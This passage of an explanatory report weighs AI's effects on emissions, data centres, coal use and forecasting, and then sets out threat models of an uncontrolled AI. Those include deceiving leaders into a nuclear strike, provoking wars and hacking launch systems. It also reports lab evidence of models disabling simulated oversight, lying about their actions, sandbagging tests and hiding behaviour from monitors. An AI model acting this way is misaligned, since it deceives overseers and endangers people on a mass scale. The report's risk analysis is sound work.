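The electricity assumption looks very optimistic. A solar panel's output depends mostly on sunlight. AI can reduce the power wasted when the grid is full, but most large grids waste less than a tenth of their wind and solar power. If AI raised output by 5% instead of 20%, the saving would be about 0.45 billion tonnes. The food estimate requires a big change in diets, and American sales of plant-based meat have fallen since 2021.

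Earlier work by Microsoft with PwC projected emission savings from AI of 1 to 2.5 billion tonnes by 2030, and work by Google with BCG projected 2.6 to 5.3 billion tonnes. Stern and colleagues point out that companies selling AI carried out these studies and did not fully disclose their methods.

Actual savings to date are probably much smaller. Google estimates that nine of its products, including thermostats and fuel-saving routes in Google Maps, helped users avoid 41 million tonnes of emissions in 2025 (Brandt (2026), in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*). That is 3% of the IEA's figure for 2035. It also depends on Google's own estimate of what users would have emitted without these products, which nobody can observe directly.

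### How extra consumption cancels a saving

The rebound effect can shrink any of these savings. Suppose a city's cars drive 10 billion km a year and emit 0.2 kg of carbon dioxide per km, or 2 million tonnes in total. AI then cuts emissions per km by 10%, which would save 200,000 tonnes if people drove the same distance. But driving is now cheaper and easier. If people drive 11.1% further, the emissions are

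11.11 billion km × 0.18 kg = 2 million tonnes

and the whole saving is gone. In general, if AI cuts emissions per unit of use by a share *s*, the saving disappears when use grows by *s* / (1 − *s*).

For ordinary efficiency gains in heating and driving, studies usually find that direct rebound cancels 10 to 30% of the saving. Self-driving cars could be an exception because they free up the driver's time. The IEA mentions the risk that they draw people away from public transport. In a 2018 experiment, Mustapha Harb and colleagues gave 13 households in the San Francisco area a free chauffeur for a week to imitate a self-driving car, and the distance their cars travelled rose by 83%. The cars would have had to emit 45% less per km to keep total emissions the same. The experiment was very small, and real self-driving cars won't be free, but the increase is still worrying. Electric cars running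 on clean power would avoid most of the extra emissions.

AI also helps companies extract oil and gas by interpreting underground surveys, steering drills and predicting when pumps will fail. In 2019, ExxonMobil and Microsoft said a partnership on data analysis could help raise output in the Permian Basin, an American oil region, by up to 50,000 barrels of oil equivalent a day. Burning that much would emit about 7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, at about 0.4 tonnes per barrel. The net increase in emissions would be smaller, perhaps half as much, because some of this oil would replace oil from elsewhere.

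A single project has a minor effect, but cheaper oil extraction everywhere would lower fuel prices and slow the switch to electric cars. Burning oil emits about 12 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so AI would have to raise world oil use by about 12% to cancel the 1.4-billion-tonne cut estimated by the IEA. Better drilling alone seems unlikely to raise oil use that much.

Faster economic growth is probably a bigger threat to AI's energy savings. The IEA estimated in April 2026 that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3% of the energy that final users consume. The extra 1 to 4% of energy demand from AI-driven growth could use up the entire saving.

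### Company pledges and clean power

Google and Amazon are moving away from their net-zero targets. Google aims to reach net-zero emissions by 2030, but the emissions it counts towards that goal rose 18% in 2025, to 81% above their 2019 level, according to ESG Dive. Amazon's target is 2040, but emissions from the electricity it buys rose 34% in a year, the broadcaster DW reports.

Google's operational emissions fell 2% in 2025 even though its electricity use rose 37%. This is possible because Google subtracts the clean power it has bought, even if a solar farm produced it at a different hour than a data centre used it. Emissions from its suppliers, including makers of chips and servers in Asia, rose 25%.

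The purchases help to finance new power plants. In 2025 Google signed contracts for more than 12 GW of new clean energy, which should eventually generate about 48 TWh a year, roughly as much electricity as Greece uses. But Google used about 32 TWh in 2024, and if its demand keeps growing by 37% a year, the growth will absorb those 48 TWh in a little over two years. The contracts would then mostly stop Google's new demand from raising emissions, and do little to replace existing coal and gas plants. *Distribution and Management of Datacenter Load Decoupling* (2025) makes a similar criticism, because grids are adding gas plants to support data centres whose owners buy renewable power.

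Clean-power purchases probably speed the wider shift to clean energy most when they pay for technologies that other buyers avoid. A contract for an ordinary solar farm that would have found another buyer changes very little. According to the IEA, a data-centre operator recently signed a contract for the largest battery project ever, with four times the capacity of the previous largest. If early orders like this make long-lasting storage cheaper, other grids will benefit too.

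### Coal plants that stay open

American coal plants are closing more slowly than planned. Operators intended to retire 8.5 GW of capacity in 2025 but retired only 2.6 GW, the least since 2010, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *U.S. coal-fired generating capacity retired in 2025 was the least* (2026). The Department of Energy used emergency orders to keep several plants available, and other operators chose to delay closing theirs.

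Data centres are one of several reasons the US Department of Energy has ordered coal plants to keep running. In June 2026, the Department ordered a Florida coal unit to stay open partly to serve potential data centres, even though it rated the state's long-term risk of power shortages as normal (Howland (2026), in *DOE orders OUC's 465-MW coal unit in Florida to continue running*). In the best-known case, an appeals court struck down an order for the Campbell plant in Michigan in September (Howland (2026), in *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). The Department issued a seventh order in November, and the owner has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open (Walton (2026), in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order*).

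These orders have affected emissions less than the headlines suggest. *How much electricity are 202(c) power plants producing?* (Howland, 2026) reports that two of the six plants that received the orders in 2025 generated no electricity in the first quarter of 2026. *Data centers are slowing America's shift away from coal* (Bittle, 2026) attributes the rise in coal emissions to plants across the country generating more electricity. Utilities in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, almost doubled their coal generation.

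The EIA's *U.S. Energy-Related Carbon Dioxide Emissions, 2025* (2026) allows a rough estimate of AI's share of the rise in power-sector emissions, which was 58 million tonnes in 2025. Coal generation rose by 85 TWh while gas generation fell by 64 TWh, largely because gas became more expensive relative to coal. That switch alone accounts for about 36 million tonnes, since coal emits far more per kilowatt-hour. Total generation rose by 119 TWh. If American data centres' electricity use grew at the world rate of 17%, it rose by about 33 TWh, just over a quarter of the increase in generation. Hot weather and factories also raised demand.

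If data centres caused a quarter of the rise in coal power that did not replace gas, they added about 5 million tonnes to emissions. If coal power would have fallen by 33 TWh without them, they added about 30 million tonnes. Either way, they slowed the shift away from coal in 2025. They will probably keep doing so where new plants can't connect to the grid in time, as Carter and colleagues and *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (2026) both found.

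### The votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. Twenty-one of the measures were in Ohio. In an exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a data centre in their community. Texas elected a governor who had campaigned for a moratorium. Goldman Sachs estimates that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity.

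In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) writes that people opposed the data centers because of electricity bills, water use and air pollution, especially near Black communities. People who voted to keep their bills down may not support other climate policies, so the votes don't show a wider demand to give up fossil fuels.

The effect of local votes against data centres on emissions depends on what happens to the rejected projects. A data centre that uses 5 TWh a year would emit about 1.8 million tonnes a year on the average American grid. If a vote stops it for good, the world avoids most of those emissions. It would emit about 2.5 million tonnes if the developer moved it to a site with its own gas turbines, and about 2.8 million if the computing moved to China's average grid. The votes will probably reduce emissions slightly in the next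 few years, because developers can't quickly replace sites that already have a grid connection. Rules that required new clean supply would speed the shift to clean power more reliably than local bans.

### The net effect

The table adds up AI's main effects on emissions in 2035 and shows that the net effect depends heavily on adoption. Each figure includes 0.35 billion tonnes from data centres and the 0.4 to 1.5 billion tonnes that faster economic growth would add if the world's mix of fuels stayed the same. Each is also based on the assumption that rebound cancels 30% of the savings.

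| Savings before rebound | AI raises energy demand by 1% | AI raises energy demand by 4% |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the IEA's figure (0.14 billion tonnes) | +0.65 | +1.75 |
| The IEA's Widespread Adoption Case (1.4 billion) | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| Stern and colleagues' lower figure (3.2 billion) | −1.5 | −0.4 |

Whether AI raises or lowers emissions depends on how many companies and households use it to save energy. If few do, AI raises emissions in both columns. Even wide adoption may not lower them if growth is fast and powered by today's fuels. Since little is driving adoption now, AI will more likely raise emissions slightly by 2035 than lower them.

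The effect is small in every cell of the table. Ten years at the highest or lowest figure would change warming by less than 0.01 °C. Energy policy matters more, and the IEA reaches the same conclusion about energy demand. If governments ensured that clean power met all the extra demand from growth, AI would add about 0.25 billion tonnes in the top row and save 0.6 billion with wide adoption.

A research breakthrough could outweigh all of this after 2035. If AI made batteries or clean power cheap enough to cut world emissions by an extra 5%, that would avoid about 2 billion tonnes a year, but no one can yet say how likely this is.

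### Forecasts that reduce the harm

AI can also reduce the damage from warming by improving weather forecasts, and the measured results are better in this area. Traditional forecasting models solve physical equations on a supercomputer, while AI models learn from decades of past weather. In 2023, Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared their model, GraphCast, with the leading European physics-based forecast on 1,380 measures, such as temperature at a given height several days ahead. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of them and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

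AI has also improved flood forecasts. Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google reported in 2024 that their AI system predicted extreme river floods five days ahead about as reliably as an existing global system detected them on the day they happened. Google's Flood Hub now issues alerts in more than 80 countries, according to Stern and colleagues. AI forecasts help most in poor countries with few river gauges.

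These studies measured accuracy, not lives saved. A warning helps only if people can act on it. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Cyclone Amphan killed fewer than 30 there in 2020, after the government moved more than two million people to shelters. Better forecasts, the shelters and the volunteers who spread the warning all contributed to the lower death toll.

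AI forecasts may also be least reliable for the most extreme events. In a 2025 study, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all strong tropical cyclones from a model's training data, and the model then failed to predict the strongest ones. Climate change will produce heat and storms with few precedents, so forecasters still need physics-based models as a check.

Forecasts help less with slower harms. In 2025, India's government sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers, which could help them decide when to sow. Better-timed sowing may save part of a harvest in a bad year, but it would not protect food supplies if several major farming regions became too hot or dry for their crops.

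## Nuclear and climate attacks by an AI outside human control

In all the links so far, people decide to build, fire or burn something, and AI changes what they know or can do. Some researchers also fear that a future AI system could itself use nuclear weapons or the climate to kill people or force them to obey. It would only have to keep choosing actions that lead to some result, including actions its developers never intended, and it could do this without being conscious or hating anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that extra resources and continued operation could help an AI pursue many goals, though they don't think every capable AI must seek power.

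People often confuse three outcomes: human extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Extinction is the hardest to argue for, because one must explain why nobody stopped the attack and why no group both survived it and adapted to the conditions that followed. A war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but it would not come close to causing extinction.

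### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

The most detailed public attempt at such an argument is RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Its lead researcher, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

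| Route | Main obstacle | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads can't hit everyone or contaminate all farmland, and their smoke would fall short of the ash from the impact that killed the dinosaurs | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Pathogens | Isolated communities would survive unless the AI reached them too | Possible, but likelihood unknown |
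| Climate | People could move towards the poles to escape ordinary warming, but perhaps not a deliberate effort to overheat the planet | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear |

The nuclear and climate conclusions differ because the fixed number of warheads limits how much smoke even a clever attacker could produce, while industry has no such fixed limit. But the climate finding is mostly about what industry could do under hostile control. RAND called the scenario "a potential falsification of our hypothesis" but admitted that it was unclear how AI would help bring it about, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

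RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these routes:

1. the objective of causing it
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat
3. the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
4. the ability to keep running without human maintainers

This sounds like a long list, but the items are probably linked. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be 1 in 10,000. The last three are all abilities, though, and an AI advanced enough to have one might well have the others. With a 10% chance of an AI that has all three abilities, and a 10% chance that it also has the objective, the answer is 1 in 100. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

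*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that RAND's researchers were trying to predict the plans of an AI much smarter than themselves, and gave no reason why it would use only the three methods they considered. One reader answered that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked for an example of one that RAND had missed. The objection has some force for extinction in general, but it does little to weaken RAND's nuclear conclusion, which depends on the number of warheads and the size of the planet.

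### An AI with the power to launch

The simplest way for an AI to start a nuclear war would be for a government to give it launch authority. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race for advanced AI could lead to this by automating warfare and shortening the time for decisions in a crisis. It doubts that recent assurances from several nations rule this out. Giving an AI launch authority would require a political decision, a budget, engineers and months of testing, so officers and legislators would have many chances to object. A rival government would find the project much harder to detect. Once the system was running, the last protection would be the crews who check and carry out launch orders, unless the government had automated their jobs too. That would go further than the Soviet Union did with Perimeter.

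An AI could also try to seize this authority by hacking. RAND considered a future in which AI had already entered the nuclear decision chain and safeguards had weakened. The AI would have to break into a closely guarded network, forge an order that crews would accept, and stay hidden until they acted on it. Isolated networks and a separate line for confirming orders would help most. Both also protect against human hackers, so they are worth having even if no AI attempts this.

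### An AI that deceives the people in charge

An AI without launch authority might instead deceive somebody who has it into ordering a strike. RAND distinguishes "soft" deception, which uses messages about an adversary or a political system to convince leaders that a strike is necessary, from "hard" deception, which uses manipulated technical data or signals. A promise to keep humans in control of launch decisions would not prevent either kind.

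Hard deception is easier to catch than soft deception. The AI would have to produce matching false satellite and radar data, and a phone call to the radar station could still expose it. Soft deception could rely on a slanted selection of true reports. It would also make hard deception easier, since leaders more readily believe a false sensor reading when intelligence already points to war. The best place to stop soft deception is the intelligence assessment, where analysts using different software and the raw reports could reach their own view.

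However, the AI could not predict the result with certainty, because a leader who believed an attack was coming might send submarines to sea, call the other government or wait.

### An AI that provokes a war

Provoking a war might require the least access. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which armed forces write their red lines into the software of huge drone fleets. When one side crosses a red line, the other side's drones attack automatically, which crosses a more serious one for the first side. Leaders who try to reverse the process look weak at home. States are responsible for the killing in this scenario, but an AI with its own goals could exploit the same arrangement by causing the first incident, for example with a cyberattack that each side blames on the other.

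Governments could break this chain at several points. They could require a person to approve each escalation, and compare evidence over a hotline before retaliating. If the same AI had attacked both countries, each would have some reason to believe the other's denial.

Governments might also do harm while fighting the AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which a simulated US National Security Council had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last resorts: a worldwide internet shutdown, specialised AI tools, and a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics below. The explosion could itself start a war, because other countries' satellites would detect the missile,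 and if the pulse then disabled some of their sensors, they would have two reasons to think they were under attack.

### An AI that works slowly through industry

An AI might also harm people over years, through its use of factories, power plants and land. Critch and Tsimerman describe a version in which nobody intends to kill anyone. Machines take over most work and then gain most political influence, and their owners find it more profitable to cover farmland with solar panels than to grow food. People protest, but they no longer have the money or power to change anything, and most starve.

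A square kilometre of solar panels generates roughly 80 million kilowatt-hours a year, and the world has about 16 million km² of cropland. Panels on half of that cropland would generate about 640,000 TWh a year, more than 20 times the electricity the world used in 2025. People would see food prices rise and fields disappear long before panels covered that much land.

Raising ordinary carbon dioxide emissions would also be slow. If an AI doubled the world's 2026 emissions, the extra warming would take about 50 years to reach 1 °C. The deliberate effort that RAND considered would be faster, but the AI would have to run production on an industrial scale and hide both its purpose and its effects. Inspectors can audit factories, and scientists at monitoring stations measure changes in the air. In 2018 they reported that somebody was secretly producing an industrial chemical banned by treaty. Researchers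 traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell, but by then they had been rising for about five years. Such monitoring may therefore catch a secret programme late.

People might notice the harm and still be unable to stop it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) quotes Jan Kulveit and colleagues' description of gradual loss of control, in which humans become "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Dan Hendrycks's warning that AI agents could embed themselves in power grids and financial systems, which would make people reluctant to switch them off. It also quotes the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who thought an irrecoverable loss of control might be one to five years away but extinction 10 to 20. If he is right about the order, the last good chance to act would come well before anyone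 was dying. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends emergency plans for such failures. For a power grid, a useful plan would include regular practice at running it without the AI.

### Would the AI destroy itself?

An AI runs on chips that need electricity, cooling and people to repair them. RAND's researchers argue that if a pathogen killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". A large nuclear war would probably shut it down faster, because it would destroy power stations and grid connections, and a data centre's backup generators usually have fuel for only a few days.

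Chips also wear out. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days, which is equivalent to about 9% of the chips failing each year. At that rate, half of an AI's chips would fail in a little over seven years if nobody repaired or replaced them. Some of the faults in Meta's chips were probably fixable, but someone still had to make the repairs.

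One reply is that an AI could first build an economy that doesn't need people. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, AI systems win a war with the help of human allies, quietly build a fleet of robots to run everything, and only then kill the survivors. A RAND paper warns that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. This answers the objection to extinction by AI, but it makes a nuclear attack less likely, because an AI with its own factories and power plants would have even more to lose from nuclear war. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, the AI systems don't use nuclear weapons to kill the survivors.

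A second reply is that the AI might not plan that far ahead. The objection assumes that the AI understands what it depends on and cares about surviving, so it applies much less to a careless AI than to a careful one. A system focused on a narrow task could cause a disaster that also destroyed it, much as the models in the 2026 break-ins pursued their tests recklessly.

The AI might also threaten an attack without carrying it out. Conquerors rarely need to kill most of the people they want to control. The Existential Risk Observatory points to the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and led the Netherlands to surrender. But Germany already had an army in the country that could occupy it. An AI would need soldiers, police or robots of its own, and making a threat would reveal it to every government that could still cut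 its power. Leaders might also doubt that an AI dependent on their power grid would carry out an attack that could destroy the grid.

### Would anyone survive?

RAND is probably right that nuclear war alone would leave survivors. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, which would leave roughly three billion. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, says extinction seems unlikely but can't be ruled out.

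This objection is good against claims about extinction but poor against claims about catastrophe, because almost any nuclear exchange between large powers would exceed the threshold of one million deaths that Maas and colleagues use. The Existential Risk Observatory notes that the full RAND report treats both deception of leaders and unauthorised control of nuclear systems as serious risks, which is easy to miss in the shorter public account.

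RAND's researchers also accept that extinction could follow from a combination of attacks, or from a later disaster that a small, weakened population could not withstand. The Observatory adds that an AI in firm control would have no need to hurry. These replies leave extinction possible, but only if the AI still works after the war, which depends on its power supply.

### What current models have done

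The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded in February that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed to escape control, but not at levels that would let them escape. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reached a similar view in September, after the summer's break-ins. The table compares the public evidence with RAND's four requirements.

| Requirement | Evidence so far | What nobody has shown |
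|---|---|---|
| An objective of mass killing | Models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight | A model that formed such an objective by itself |
| Control of physical systems | AI agents broke into real companies' computers in 2026 | An AI agent inside a nuclear command system |
| Persuasion and concealment | Models have lied about their actions and deliberately scored lower on tests | Deception that lasts for months against a government's investigators |
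| Survival without people | Robots and software do more industrial work each year | An AI that maintains its own power supply and makes its own chips |

The laboratory results show that models can deceive, which matters most for the scenario in which an AI misleads leaders. They are much weaker evidence about whether a model would aim to start a war, because researchers usually create the conflict themselves by giving the model a goal and an obstacle. Payne's tournament of simulated nuclear crises has the same limitation.

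Reassuring test results may also be misleading, because models now regularly recognise that they are being tested. By the rule of thumb used earlier, 300 tests without attempted sabotage would suggest that a model attempts it less than 1% of the time, but only if the model behaves the same way when it thinks the situation is real. Developers can partly check this by monitoring models in ordinary use, which gives them far more chances to catch misbehaviour, though a model that hides its actions from testers might also hide them from monitors.

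An AI's ability to survive without people is the easiest requirement to observe from outside. Chip factories and power grids that run without human staff would be hard to conceal, whereas a model's objectives are hidden in its internal numbers. Progress towards such factories and grids would be a warning that an AI was losing its strongest practical reason not to attack.

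## Combined disasters and estimates of their probability

Nuclear war, climate change and AI can also make one another worse without any AI intending harm. For example, failed harvests could worsen a dispute between two nuclear powers, and a war between them could cut off the supply of AI chips. Each of these effects depends on several steps, and the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

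### Whether a hotter climate leads to war

The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2024* has a chapter on the convergence of climate change and nuclear weapons. But the best evidence on climate and war concerns smaller wars.

Researchers had disagreed for years about whether climate affects war much. In *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the question by interviewing 11 leading specialists, some of whom had published opposite conclusions, for six to eight hours each. The group then met for two days. It included James Fearon, who described the commitment problem behind preventive war.

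Their best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk of armed conflict over the past century. They ranked climate low among 16 causes of conflict and were less certain about its influence than about that of any other cause. Poverty, weak governments, inequality between groups and recent violence mattered much more.

They expected climate to matter more in future. On average, they thought it had substantially raised the risk in 5% of conflicts so far. They gave a 13% chance that it would do so with 2 °C of warming and a 26% chance with 4 °C, if societies otherwise stayed as they are now. Individual answers for 4 °C ranged from 10 to 50%.

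The geographer Mike Hulme's *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage* objects that readers of the study can't tell whether it attributes conflict to "climate" or to climate change. The figure of 3 to 20% includes the effects of natural droughts and hot years, so it is not the share of conflict that emissions have caused.

For nuclear war, a bigger problem is that Mach and colleagues covered only conflict within countries, because they thought wars between states had different causes. Their results could still apply indirectly, if unrest in a border region drew in a nuclear-armed neighbour.

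Climate change leading to nuclear war is easiest to imagine between India and Pakistan, because both depend on the Indus and its tributaries, which are fed partly by melting glaciers. The 1960 treaty that divides this water survived several wars and droughts before India suspended it in April 2025. India was responding to an attack in Kashmir, so in this case the conflict caused the water dispute.

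Even a fairly strong link between climate stress and nuclear war between India and Pakistan would change the worldwide risk of nuclear war only a little. If climate stress raised the risk of war between the two by 20%, and this pair accounts for 15% of the worldwide risk (a typical guess among nuclear experts), the worldwide risk would rise by 3%.

AI's part in this chain is tiny. The specialists' answers for 2 °C and 4 °C imply that each extra degree of warming adds about 6.5 percentage points to the chance that climate substantially raises the risk of conflict. AI might add or remove a hundredth of a degree over ten years, which would change that chance by less than 0.07 percentage points.

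### Soot, cold and famine

The link from nuclear war to the climate is much stronger. Burning cities produce soot, and the heat of a large enough fire can carry it into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. There it can block sunlight for years, cooling the land and shortening growing seasons, including in countries far from the war.

Lili Xia and colleagues, whose 2022 estimate of more than five billion deaths came up earlier, modelled several wars. These are three of them:

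| War | Soot in the stratosphere | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small warheads | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 larger warheads | 37 million tonnes | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 warheads | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In each case, famine kills at least nine times as many people as the explosions. Xia and colleagues assumed that international food trade would stop, which is plausible after a large war but less certain after a small one.

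Scientists mainly dispute the amount of soot. In simplified form:

soot in the stratosphere = *N* × *F* × *e* × *h*

*N* is the number of warheads that hit cities, *F* is the material each one burns, *e* is the share of that material that turns into soot, and *h* is the share of the soot that rises high enough. If *F*, *e* and *h* could each be half or double the best estimate, the soot estimate could be eight times too high or too low. For an estimate of 5 million tonnes, the true amount could be anywhere from 0.6 to 40 million.

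In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, simulated the fire from one such warhead in detail. They found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and concluded that a war with 100 small warheads would probably not cause a nuclear winter. Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and others replied that the simulated area contained too little flammable material.

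Congress requested an independent review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). It doesn't settle the dispute, because the committee did no modelling of its own. The committee found that fire models work poorly in cities, that how rubble burns is poorly understood, and that errors accumulate from one step of the modelling to the next. The uncertainty is greatest about the fires, their smoke, and how people would respond.

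The committee also proposed that future studies model four wars, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. The largest involves less than half as many warheads as the largest war that Xia and colleagues modeled. According to the National Academies, a country is more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it, though it could use more or less than half. The committee wants several research groups to simulate the same wars with different models, as climate scientists already do for warming. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) still describes scientists as divided.

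The estimate of five billion deaths is therefore best read as the result of one very large war under pessimistic assumptions about trade. But doubts about the soot offer little reassurance, since there could also be more of it than the modelers assumed.

Nuclear winter would interrupt global warming only temporarily, because the soot would clear within about a decade, while much of the carbon dioxide would stay in the air for centuries.

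### What a disaster would do to AI

Factories in Taiwan make around 90% of the most advanced chips, so a war there could stop production of most new AI hardware within weeks. Existing chips would keep working for years if they had power. At the failure rate Meta saw while training Llama 3, about 9% a year, three-quarters would still run after three years. Companies could still use their existing models but would struggle to train much larger ones.

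Climate disasters have so far caused smaller interruptions to the chip supply chain. In 2021 Taiwan had its worst drought in more than 50 years, and chipmakers brought in water by lorry and kept producing. In September 2024 Hurricane Helene closed the mines in North Carolina that supply most of the very pure quartz used to make chips, but they began to reopen within weeks. Warming would have to damage several parts of the supply chain at once to hold back AI for long.

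A disaster could also make people rely more on AI. When YouTube sent many of its moderators home in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, it let software remove videos without human review. Removals roughly doubled, to about 11 million in three months. YouTube restored about half of the videos whose owners appealed, compared with less than a quarter normally, and brought back more human reviewers that autumn.

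A nuclear headquarters might not be able to correct its mistakes later, as YouTube could. Suppose a limited nuclear exchange killed half of a country's warning staff. Its commanders might give the remaining work to software that nobody had tested for it, just when false alarms were easiest to believe. In this way, a disaster could increase the danger from existing AI even if it slowed AI development. This is speculation, but governments can reduce the risk cheaply by deciding in advance which tasks they will not automate in an emergency.

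### A war that interrupts solar geoengineering

Some scientists have proposed cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. No country does this on a large scale, but it might cost only several billion dollars a year, far less than replacing fossil fuels. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes how this kind of cooling could combine with a nuclear war.

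1. Emissions stay high, and governments use the particles to hold temperatures down.
2. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within about five years, so governments have to keep spraying.
3. A nuclear war, or another disaster of that size, destroys the ability to continue.
4. Temperatures rise by about 2 °C a decade, ten times the current rate, until they reach the level they would have reached without the particles.
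5. The survivors, short of fuel, fertiliser and weather forecasts, have to grow food in a climate that may suit different crops every few years.

Baum and colleagues could not rule out human extinction, but they stressed that nobody had studied how well a collapsed society would cope. If nuclear war caused the collapse, farmers would face rapid cooling from soot, then rapid warming as both the soot and the particles cleared.

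A war would have to be enormous to stop a spraying programme that many countries shared. Baum and colleagues think that neither world war would have been large enough, because the United States and some other industrial countries kept their technology intact. A smaller disaster could stop a programme run by one country, but its neighbours could take over the spraying and phase it out slowly.

AI would affect this chain of events mainly by changing the chance of war. Suppose that governments spray aerosols for 50 years to cool the climate, and that the risk of a war large enough to interrupt the programme is 0.5% a year. The chance of such an interruption over the 50 years is then 22%. If AI raises the yearly risk by a fifth, to 0.6%, that chance rises to 26%. Cutting emissions during the programme would reduce the warming that follows an interruption.

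Andy Parker and Peter Irvine are less worried about an interruption. They argued in 2018 that rapid warming would begin only after some months, and that several countries could keep spare equipment ready. Their argument is good for a technical failure or a local war, but weaker for a war that destroys industry on several continents. *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* treats the question as still open. Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, argue that interventions of this kind need much closer study because their unforeseen effects could be dramatic.

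Baum and colleagues argue that the decision depends on whether a double catastrophe is more or less likely to destroy civilisation than climate change alone. A government that expected AI to raise the risk of nuclear war would have another reason to prefer cutting emissions.

### Rivalry as a common cause

Rivalry between countries raises the risk of nuclear war, leads armed forces to adopt AI faster, and makes climate agreements harder to reach. An analyst who overlooks this rivalry could greatly overestimate AI's effect on the risk of war.

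Suppose, for illustration, that half of all years are tense and half are calm, and that AI has no effect on the risk of nuclear war.

| | Tense years | Calm years |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of nuclear war | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Chance that armed forces rush to adopt AI | 90% | 30% |

In this example, AI has no effect on the risk, so a ban on military AI would not change it. The risk averages 0.5% a year, but it is 0.65% in years when armed forces rush to adopt AI and 0.275% in other years. An analyst who compared the two would wrongly conclude that AI more than doubles the risk.

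Disasters that share a cause are also more likely to happen together. Bad relations between countries could leave a dispute over geoengineering unresolved and also raise the risk of a war that interrupts the geoengineering. Baum and colleagues mention that Russia might oppose the cooling because warmth helps its farming and Arctic shipping. Treating the dispute and the war as independent would understate the chance that both happen.

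### Published estimates

In 2022 Congress ordered an assessment of six global hazards over the next 30 years, including AI, nuclear war and severe climate change. The resulting RAND report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), reports that estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%. It puts the chance of more than 4 °C of warming below 1% and calls the likelihood of a catastrophe involving AI "deeply uncertain".

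Willis and colleagues chose not to compare the hazards mainly by probability. Nobody can calculate how a president will behave in a crisis, and a single ranking would make a guess about it look as reliable as astronomers' calculations of how often large asteroids hit the Earth.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to get numbers anyway by asking large groups of experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. Its *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 forecasters estimated various catastrophic risks. Williams, Karger and colleagues then surveyed a larger group of nuclear specialists for the institute in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024). They also list older surveys, two of which are in the table.

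| Survey | Event | Who answered | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 11 nuclear experts | 29% |
| 2005 | A nuclear attack within ten years | 79 security experts | 20% |
| 2022 tournament | Nuclear weapons reduce the world's population by at least 10% by 2050 | 12 experts | 3.4% |
| | | 88 superforecasters | 1.8% |
| 2024 study | Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people within five years, before 2045 | 110 experts | 5% |
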